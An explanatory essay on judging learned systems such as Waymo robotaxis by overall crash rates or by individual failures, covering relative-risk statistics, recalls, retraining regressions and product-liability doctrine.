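# Judging learned systems by their overall record or by individual failures: safety measurement and liability

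## The question and the terms it needs

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Examples include driverless taxis, chatbots and software that reads medical scans. Such a system can cause less harm than people do at the same task and still sometimes make a mistake that a careful person would not. Regulators, courts and accident investigators must then decide how much weight to give the overall record and how much to give the mistake. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, and much of that from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars have driven themselves for more than 200 million miles.

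In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices. In GHSA's statement *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Adkins argued that people should judge these technologies by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by overreactions to one viral video or isolated incident. He pointed out that human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads, and that the public quietly accepts this while expecting machines to be flawless. The statement also calls for giving officials the tools to spot emerging safety problems and respond to them.

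Jenifer Hanki's complaint against Waymo concerns a single crash. According to Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), the firm that represents her, Hanki was cycling in a marked bike lane in San Francisco on February 16, 2025, when a passenger opened the rear door of a stopped Waymo into her path. Futurism reported that the door threw her into the air and that she hit a second Waymo, which had also pulled into the bike lane. She sued Waymo and Alphabet that June. These details are allegations. Hanki said that taxi and Uber drivers watch the traffic and often lock the doors or guide passengers out safely, and that the Waymo did none of this.

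Adkins wants aggregate evaluation, which means judging a system by its rate of harm over all its use, usually against a benchmark such as human drivers. Hanki's lawsuit requires case-by-case evaluation, which means asking whether the system's behaviour in one event was acceptable. A system can pass the first and fail the second, so even if all of the numbers Adkins cited are right, a court can learn almost nothing from them about whether a car should have stopped in that lane or warned its passenger about the door.

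### How a driving system learns

Waymo trains its driving software to handle events such as a ball rolling into the road, rather than writing a complete list of instructions for them. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is the company's own account of how this works. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a large neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable settings. Training adjusts those settings until the network can predict what other road users will do and propose a sensible path for the car. The early training data came largely from people driving, but the company now has far more from its own driverless trips.

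Engineers also train the network by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The full model is too big to run in a car, so they train a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour. A separate program, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches records from cars on the road for poor driving. The company generates a better response for each case and adds it to the training data, then tests the retrained software in simulation before releasing it.

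The word "mainly" matters in the definition of a learned system because people can also set limits on what the system does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a second onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. People chose those limits, but the car's behavior within them comes mostly from training.

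All the cars in a fleet share this software, so if it misreads a police officer's hand signal, every car is prone to the same mistake, whereas a human driver's failing is limited to that driver. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls because its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. In August of that year, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that its newer models help the car understand.

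Because all the cars in a fleet run the same software, both individual failures and the overall record are stronger evidence than they would be for a human driver. One strange failure is more worrying than the same failure in one person, because thousands of cars could repeat it. The fleet's mileage is also more informative than any person's, because no one lives long enough to drive that far. But the software changes with each release, so a record of 200 million miles covers a series of closely related versions, and the current version has driven only the last part of it.

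### Operating domain and levels of automation

A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks its makers intend it for. For cars, the technical term is operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the field's vocabulary, gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. According to the guide, a developer who states the domain and the level of automation "makes a promise to the public" about what the feature can do.

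A crash rate is good evidence only for the domain where it was measured. The Insurance Institute cautioned that the findings of its own study may not hold for places where Waymo might operate in the future, or for other robotaxi companies, Smart Cities Dive reported.

The levels of automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could). Two of them matter most for judging safety:

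- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road, supervise the system and step in when necessary. That person is still driving.
- At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its operating domain, and nobody in the car needs to supervise. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave its domain, the system itself must bring the car to a safe state, for instance by parking at the roadside.

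Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. A level describes the feature in use, not the whole car, so one car can have features at several levels. It also describes the role the design assigns to the human, not what the human actually does, so a driver who stops paying attention to a Level 2 system is still the driver. The crash record of a Level 2 feature therefore reflects both the machine and the people supervising it, and it is hard to divide the credit or blame between them. When a Level 4 feature is in use, the system is clearly the driver.

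At Level 4, the machine must also notice when conditions have gone beyond what it can handle, which people used to do without much thought. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, explain why this is hard for a learned system. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, they write, the system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The system would have no indication that it had reached the limit of what it can handle.

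### Three decisions inside the word "safe"

Much of the argument between people like Adkins and people like Hanki comes from using one word for three decisions an authority may have to make: whether to permit a system, whether to correct or withdraw one already in use, and whether to compensate someone it has hurt.

An authority deciding whether to permit a system wants to know how much harm to expect across the whole operating domain. The best possible evidence is a long record from that domain. A new system has no such record, so its developer has to offer simulations, track tests and engineering arguments instead. Permission also applies only within set boundaries. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves a defined domain, and Waymo attached a map of the one approved on November 21, 2025 to a filing with the state's utilities commission.

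The useful evidence for correcting a system is a failure pattern, a group of failures that share an identifiable cause or situation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, oversees recalls. In Koopman and Widen's account, it looks for a specific behaviour or fault that it can link to a pattern of harmful events, and it has not historically asked whether the vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. The November recalls fit that description. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) ties each of them to a particular situation on the road, and both faults would have been just as worth fixing if the vehicles had a good average record.

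A regulator can restrict a system's permission to operate while the company is correcting the system. Waymo issued safety recalls within days of California banning robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The ban limited where the cars could drive, and the company was separately correcting how they behaved.

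A compensation decision concerns one past event and one injured person. A court can use video, sensor logs and witnesses to work out what the car did, and then ask what it should have done. Proposals differ on whether the fleet's record should count too. Some would let it settle the manufacturer's liability, while others would keep the inquiry on the individual crash. The three decisions need not agree. A state could reasonably let a robotaxi service keep running in the same month that a regulator demands a repair and a jury awards damages to a cyclist.

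### Two standards for acceptable risk

Relative risk is the system's rate of harm divided by the human benchmark, which is the rate of harm among people doing the same task in comparable conditions. A value below 1 means the system is safer. The Insurance Institute's finding of 68% fewer crashes corresponds to a relative risk of 0.32 for crashes of that kind.

Positive risk balance requires a system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces, which means its relative risk for total harm must be below 1. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 as one condition among several. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry tends to single it out, and that Waymo and its former rival Cruise made it their main public argument for safety. They doubt that it is strong enough for that role, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish.

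Absence of unreasonable risk is a broader criterion. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety this way. In the standard, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, carmakers list the hazards, analyse each one and reduce its risk until it is no longer unreasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add these risks together, but UL 4600, a later standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends it.

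A car could meet the first criterion and fail the second. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it calculates that the intersection is clear, and a study showing that this improves overall safety by preventing rear-end collisions. They expect people would still call the risk unreasonable, because the manufacturer would have automated a violation of traffic law. NHTSA has overseen a recall of a real driving automation system whose programming let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

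The broader criterion is weak because nobody has fixed where "unreasonable" begins. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that a 2022 European Union regulation leaves manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria for automated driving systems. They explain that at Level 2 and below, the human driver's abilities served as a stand-in for acceptable risk because the driver could overrule the machine, but that this stand-in is gone from Level 3 upwards. Waymo uses both ideas in a single post, where it advertises a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers and states that it releases new software only after confirming the absence of unreasonable risk under its own safety framework.

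### Four legal terms

McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching case, names negligence and product liability as the likely grounds for a claim after such a crash. Negligence concerns someone's conduct, while product liability concerns the product and involves the other three terms below.

**Negligence** is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A shopkeeper who sees oil on the floor and leaves it there until a customer slips has been negligent, even if thousands of other customers walked through the shop safely. According to Enjuris, a legal information site, a person injured in a car crash must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and an injury that resulted from the breach.

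A **design defect** is a fault in a product's design, shared by every unit, that makes it less safe than the law requires. A kettle model has a design defect if its lid falls open whenever anybody pours. A single kettle that left the factory with a cracked handle has a manufacturing defect. Since a whole fleet runs the same software, a flaw in what that software has learned looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

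The **risk-utility test** is one test courts use to decide whether a design is defective. A design fails if a feasible alternative would have prevented more harm than it cost. Suppose an electric heater starts fires when it tips over, and a cheap switch would have cut the power. The heater fails the test if the switch would have saved more in burns and damage than it added in cost. Courts compare the heater with a better heater, not with the coal fire it replaced. A robotaxi that is much safer than human drivers could also fail if an affordable design change would have prevented a crash and others like it.

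**Strict liability** is liability for causing harm, without proof of fault. If a sealed bottle of lemonade bursts in a customer's hand, the bottler can owe damages even if it took every sensible precaution. In product cases, the injured person generally still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so what counts as a defect still matters.

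## Why systems trained on data are said to need judging as a whole

Advocates of judging learned systems as a whole often start from how engineers build them. Training lowers the average error but leaves some errors behind. Those errors differ from the ones people make, so the few that reach a court or the news tend to look absurd. Everything a system has learned is stored in one large set of adjustable settings, so a change that corrects one error can cause others. Advocates conclude that a fair judge must compare whole systems with people or with each other, not pick out one failure. Most of this reasoning is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to.

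### Training lowers an average

Take a program that labels photographs. Engineers show it N pictures with known labels. For each picture they calculate a penalty, which is larger the less probability the program gave to the correct label. Then they adjust the program's settings to make the average penalty as small as possible:

average penalty = (1/N) × Σ −log p(correct label for picture i)

The formula gives every picture equal weight. An adjustment that helps slightly on 9,000 pictures and spoils the answer on ten can still lower the average error, in which case training keeps it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) likewise states that this kind of training reduces the chance of error over all samples but does not constrain what the program does on a specific sample or in a specific region of the data.

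Engineers can give some cases more weight, and Waymo searches its records for poor driving to train on, but they are still adjusting an average. The trained network has no line of code that tells the car to stop for a chain across a driveway.

### Machines and people crash for different reasons

In a September 2022 essay, *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued that driving software avoids most of the crashes humans cause because it does not drink, speed or follow too closely, but that it has other crashes any human driver would have easily avoided. His examples include a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white truck in bright sunlight in 2016, and a series of Teslas that hit stationary emergency vehicles, which a human driver would have noticed about eight seconds before impact. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so in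 each case a person was also supposed to be watching the road.

Level 4 cars have made similar mistakes with nobody supervising. When NHTSA investigated Waymo in 2024, it listed collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Several of these were "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". NHTSA knew of no alleged injuries.

Wagner wrote that taking such crashes as proof of danger "confuses spectacular individual cases with statistically measured performance per kilometre or mile". One crash does not make a vehicle unreasonably dangerous, he argued, and it certainly does not prove that people would do better overall. About 2,600 people a year were dying on German roads and 43,000 on American ones, so halving the deaths would save 1,300 and 21,500 lives a year. In 2022 he had to rely on forecasts that automation would reduce crashes. The Insurance Institute's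 figures on Waymo, from four years later, provide the kind of measurement he lacked.

A learned system follows traffic law only as far as its training and the checks around it make it do so. Waymo's cars, for example, have passed stopped school buses and driven into closed lanes. These failures weaken Wagner's claim that machines would outdo human drivers through obedience rather than skill. His reason was that a properly programmed system "never speeds, and otherwise complies with all traffic rules". The essay's main point still holds, because it requires only that machines and people mostly fail in different situations.

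Researchers can measure how far two sets of errors overlap, at least for simple tasks. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) does this for people and image-recognition networks with a measure called error consistency. Suppose a person and a network each label 95% of pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Raw agreement therefore reveals little, so error consistency counts only agreement beyond chance. Most of the information comes from the few pictures that one of them got wrong.

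Driving is harder to study this way because nobody can rerun the same moment of traffic with a human driver. Companies and investigators have to model what a person would have done.

### A hundred crashes against twenty

Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 injury crashes and a machine causes 20. An attentive human would have avoided 15 of the machine's crashes but would also have crashed in the other five.

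Of the 100 crashes that human drivers would have, only five still happen when the machine drives. The machine prevents 95 and adds 15 of its own, so the total falls by 80, to 20. A reviewer who reads the machine's crash files sees only those 20, including 15 that a human driver would have avoided, because the 95 prevented crashes leave no files.

Waymo's account of a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica gives a possible example of a shared crash, one that a human driver would also have had. A child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo estimated in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that a fully attentive human would also have hit the child, at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and two federal agencies have opened investigations into the crash.

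The example uses two different standards of human driving. The 100 crashes come from real drivers, some of them drunk or looking at their phones, while the 15 are judged against an attentive driver. A distracted driver might have had some of those 15 crashes too. If that is true of three of them, the machine has prevented 92 crashes and added 12. The net fall is still 80, because it depends only on the two totals.

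The share of strange crashes is also a poor guide to safety. If engineers eliminated the five shared crashes and changed nothing else, the machine would be safer. But every remaining file would describe a crash that an attentive person would have avoided, so the record would look worse to a reviewer. To work out the net fall in crashes, the reviewer needs the distance driven and a fair estimate of how many crashes people would have had over that distance, which the crash files don't provide.

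### What retraining breaks

The claim that a correction can cause new errors is supported by the most direct measurements. Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. In machine learning, a negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied negative flips, the cases one model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, in networks that label photographs. They compared two networks with the same design and training pictures but different random starting settings. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. Swapping one for the other would leave the average unchanged, but about 5% of the pictures would go from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

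The researchers then tried two methods to prevent this. One, focal distillation, penalises the new network for departing from the old network's output, with a penalty six times as heavy on pictures that the old network got right. The other replaces each network with an ensemble, in this case 16 networks whose outputs are averaged. They call the general aim of lowering the overall error and the negative flips together positive-congruent training.

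| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Same design, focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Same design, ensembles of 16 | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% |
| Larger design | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Larger design, focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.53% | 2.92% |

Moving to a larger design is closest to an ordinary product upgrade. For every 10,000 pictures, the new network corrected 928 old mistakes and introduced 489 new ones, a net reduction of 439. Focal distillation removed many of the new mistakes but lost some of the overall gain, and ensembles require too much computation to run at scale.

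Later methods have reduced these drawbacks. *ELODI* (2022) trains one network to imitate an ensemble, so that only one has to run. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied networks that have to learn new categories. Ordinary retraining produced 9.15% negative flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their method produced 6.09%, and the overall error stayed about the same (32.76% against 32.88%).

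Updated language models can also fail on cases that earlier versions got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of these "negative flips" above 60% for some updates and tasks. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The researchers cut the rate by up to about 40% by adding a component trained for compatibility with the old model.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared small open models from successive releases. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the newer model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older one had answered correctly wrong. That is 29.3% of the older model's correct answers, or about 12% of all the questions, the measure Yan and colleagues used. On a set of mathematics problems,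 accuracy rose by 7.5 points, and the newer model failed only 180 of the 3,437 problems that the older one had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that would predict the flips, but found none that worked across tasks and updates. In three trials they sent the riskiest-looking 10% of questions back to the old model, and only one trial produced a clear net gain.

Some apparent flips are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. To separate real changes from luck, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two versions of Meta's open model, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while roughly one question in ten became reliably easier for the model and about as many became reliably harder. These shares are approximate, since the paper gives the number of changed questions as 426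 in one place and 591 in another. For the Qwen update, the number of questions that got worse was within the range expected by chance. The usual method of asking each question once gives only a rough count of a language model's flips. In his test, it flagged 329 changes, 83 of which were within ordinary variation, and missed 179 real ones.

Models that label photographs or answer quiz questions can lose abilities when they are trained further, and researchers have found the same problem in driving models, where errors can cause crashes. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a general image-and-text model that, after researchers retrained it for driving, missed curbs and rocks it had recognised before and planned unsafe paths as a result. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of reinforcement learning lowered a driving model's success rate in simulation from 55.09% to 45.12%, which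 the researchers attributed to forgetting.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the experiment most like Waymo's own practice of training on bad driving. Retraining a driving model on its failures over four rounds raised its score on the targeted skill from 0.390 to 0.796, but also raised a measure of error on the original tasks by 41.3%. Mixing old training data back in at a rate of 50% reduced the improvement by about 7%, to a score of 0.767, and reduced the increase in error by about 90%, to 4.3%.

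The risk is real, and engineers can measure it and prevent most of it. These figures come from research models tested on benchmarks or in simulators, so they do not show how often an update makes a commercial fleet worse at something.

### How much the argument proves

A crash that any person would have avoided does not prove that a system is worse than people, because a system much safer than people would also have such crashes.

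Judging a system by its overall record requires a long record. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a new system kills somebody in its first million. If the system were exactly as safe as people, there would be only about a 1% chance of a death that early. The death doesn't prove that the system is less safe, but it is strong evidence, and the system hasn't driven enough miles to give a reliable average to weigh against it.

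The argument does not show that a particular failure was unavoidable. Training on an average explains why some errors remain, but not why this one did, whether the company foresaw it, or whether a cheap fix existed. If a software update for the machine with 20 crashes prevented ten of its 15 unusual ones and caused two new ones, the total would fall to 12. The two new crashes would be a reason to retest the whole system before release, but not to leave the fault alone. Anyone who defends leaving a known fault in place because fixes can backfire should have to show that this fix did, or probably would.

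Single failures are still informative when a system is judged as a whole. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The month before, six Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones. These events would barely change a crash rate, but they were enough for Waymo to restrict freeway driving, and they pointed to the kind of failure pattern that leads to recalls.

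Wagner would agree with much of this. He called investigating and remedying such weak spots "the obvious task", wanted manufacturers to be liable for their driving software, and thought regulators were best placed to notice patterns. His legal test of defect also compares whole systems, but nothing in his essay supports ignoring a crash because the system's average record is good.

Judging systems as a whole does not require accepting every system that beats people. In *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, an essay on Oxford Law Blogs, the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller argues that if the only aim is to reduce the total cost of accidents, a machine that is marginally safer than people should be allowed on the road. But someone who sees people and machines as different in kind can consistently require a much larger safety margin. He points out that we are necessarily surrounded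 by other people, while machines are there because somebody decided to admit them. Facts about training are relevant to how two systems should be compared, but they cannot settle how much safer than people a machine must be, which is a moral choice.

### Systems that also contain written rules

The argument is strongest for a system that consists entirely of one trained network. Waymo's cars also carry a second onboard system, whose limits people chose. If a fault lies in a written rule, an engineer can find and change it without altering the network's settings. The car's behaviour still needs retesting, but the company can no longer say that the fault couldn't be separated from the system's average performance.

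Some corrections have appeared limited to one kind of fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles to improve how they detected chains, gates and similar barriers. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA cited that recall when it closed its investigation two months later.

The school-bus fault has been harder to fix. Waymo's cars would stop for a bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it had designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles. This suggests that a deliberate design choice may have contributed to the fault, and engineers can look up a design choice and revise it. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that most of the violations under investigation happened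 after Waymo said it had deployed the update, and NHTSA was asking whether the update had failed.

In its recall report on the construction zones, Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first could be a problem with how the software ranks dangers and the second a problem with perception, and the wording doesn't specify which one mattered in a given case. Every affected car had the new software by June 29, but the November recall over closed freeway lanes still followed, and Waymo was working on a remedy for that one. Looking for the cause of a failure is easier when a system has separate parts, but the parts act together on the road, so repairing one may not be enough.

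Waymo's response in June also included changes that did not require retraining. The company kept its cars off freeways for a while, improved its information about planned construction, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. Measures like these cannot damage a network's existing abilities, such as recognizing curbs. A company that says it cannot safely retrain quickly can usually still restrict where its cars drive.

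Engineers can partly isolate changes to the learned part too. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds small components to a driving model for hard cases, which reduced forgetting by 41% compared with retuning the whole model by reinforcement learning. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) goes further by leaving the answers of a model that answers questions about images unchanged and adding only the option to decline. The model may then decline a question it would have answered correctly, but it cannot replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A car has no equally safe way to decline, since stopping in a live traffic lane is hazardous.

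The same paper describes earlier work that constrains an update by holding negative flips to zero or to a fixed limit. A regulator could similarly require each release of a driving system to pass every safety test that the previous release passed, or to fail no more than a stated number of them. The company would then have to answer for the system's overall record and for each thing it used to do correctly. The rule would cover only situations that somebody had thought to test.

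## Measuring relative risk against human performance

Four numbers are enough to calculate a system's relative risk:

relative risk = (system's crashes ÷ system's miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Dividing Waymo's crash rate by the human crash rate is trivial, but deciding which crashes to count and which human drivers to compare against is hard. Most of the disagreement about Waymo's record is over those choices.

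### The ratio and its interval

The Insurance Institute's July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines*, is a good worked example because it includes all the counts. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 64 crashes of driverless Waymos between 2021 and 2024 that they judged serious enough for a police report. The cars had driven 49.957 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The relative risk is 1.28 ÷ 4.06, or about 0.32. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the distance in which Waymo had 64.

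The robotaxi and human rates both count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Waymo's safety data page gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the first figure would overstate the fleet's risk relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

The 64 is partly luck. The same cars on the same roads could have had 58 crashes, or 71. Statisticians usually model this kind of luck with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of crashes is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

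P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

The 95% interval for μ runs from 49.3, the smallest value that would produce 64 or more crashes 2.5% of the time, to 81.7, the largest that would produce 64 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 203 gives a relative risk between 0.24 and 0.40 (Teoh and colleagues give 0.25 to 0.40). As a shortcut, the margin is roughly 1.96 ÷ √k, which for 64 crashes is 25% either way.

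The human benchmark adds almost nothing to the uncertainty because it is based on 900,000 crashes. But the interval accounts only for chance, and counting the wrong crashes or choosing the wrong human drivers for comparison can each change the result more than chance can.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Robotaxi companies report a larger share of their crashes than ordinary drivers do. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 order, and until that order changed in June 2025, they had to report almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

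Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from all the companies. Many were duplicates. For instance, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, each filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 because the incident happened off public roads (88), a human was driving (107) or the event didn't count as a crash (76), with some excluded for more than one reason. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

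Next they read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's fame. At least two of the three had to agree. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene generally did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, a total of 159, or 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

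Deciding which crashes to count affects the result more than any other step. The 736 crashes from the federal file included 372 involving driverless Waymos. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles and a relative risk of 1.8, nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 that got a firm "yes" would give a relative risk of 0.12, about an eighth of the human rate. The first figure is unfair to Waymo because it compares crashes that only scratched a bumper with human crashes that the police recorded. The second leaves out crashes that many people would have reported.

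There are two ways to check where Teoh and colleagues drew the line. First, the federal file records whether the police were involved. They were in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes rather than too few. Second, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the same test. It labelled 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If that excess held for Waymo's driverless crashes too, the relative risk would rise to about 0.39.

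The companies write these descriptions, which Jang found to be a weakness for anyone who relies on them. In 46% of the crashes where the federal form named a police agency, the model labeled the crash "not reportable" and the description never mentioned the police. The model's answers also tended to follow the company's account of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's answer matched the damage in only seven. Human readers may be less influenced by the company's account, but they were reading the same text, much of it with passages blacked out.

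### Four cities, four answers

The overall figure combines very different results. The intervals in this table apply the Poisson method above to each city's count.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% interval for relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.16–0.34 |
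| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.42–0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.11–0.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 0.13–3.7 |

The Austin result is too uncertain to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Two crashes are compatible with cars that are anywhere from eight times safer to nearly four times more dangerous.

Waymo's advantage was smaller in San Francisco. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that this might come from inconsistent police reporting, and the study's numbers support this. Human drivers had injury crashes at nearly the same rate in San Francisco (1.27 per million miles) as in Phoenix (1.33), but their rate for all police-reported crashes was about half as high in San Francisco. The most likely explanation is that fewer minor crashes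 end up in police files there, although Arizona's lower damage threshold ($300 against California's $1,000) may account for some of the gap. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, in line with the other cities, though Waymo had only five such crashes there.

Waymo's miles and the human miles are spread differently over the four cities, but adjusting for this changes the overall ratio only slightly. If human drivers had covered the same number of miles as Waymo in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes instead of 203, and the relative risk would be 0.33.

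### Companies that publish no mileage

The 159 reportable crashes also included 50 involving Cruise's cars, ten involving Zoox's and ten involving other companies' cars. Nobody can calculate crash rates from those counts, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report monthly mileage by location. It also asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash and an end to blacking out whole crash descriptions.

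Jang's study compares driverless cars with human drivers without using mileage. Every rear-end collision between two cars has one car that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers as a group have a ratio of hitting to being hit of 1. For driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo, it was 0.14, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45. Jang notes that the method could mislead if a car brakes abruptly, because being hit more often lowers its ratio. Teoh and colleagues, who had Waymo's mileage, could rule that out for Waymo. Other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the interval just reaches no difference.

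A ratio like this describes a fleet's mix of crashes. A company whose cars crashed ten times as often as people would have the same ratio as Waymo if its mix of crashes were the same.

### How many miles are enough

A fleet that has never had a fatal crash has an observed rate of zero, but that doesn't mean its risk is zero. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without an event is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% and solving for r gives

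upper limit on r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

So after n miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by n.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and they calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If there were one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

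Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. For a fleet with a true death rate s and a human rate h, Kalra and Paddock used

n = s × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − s))²

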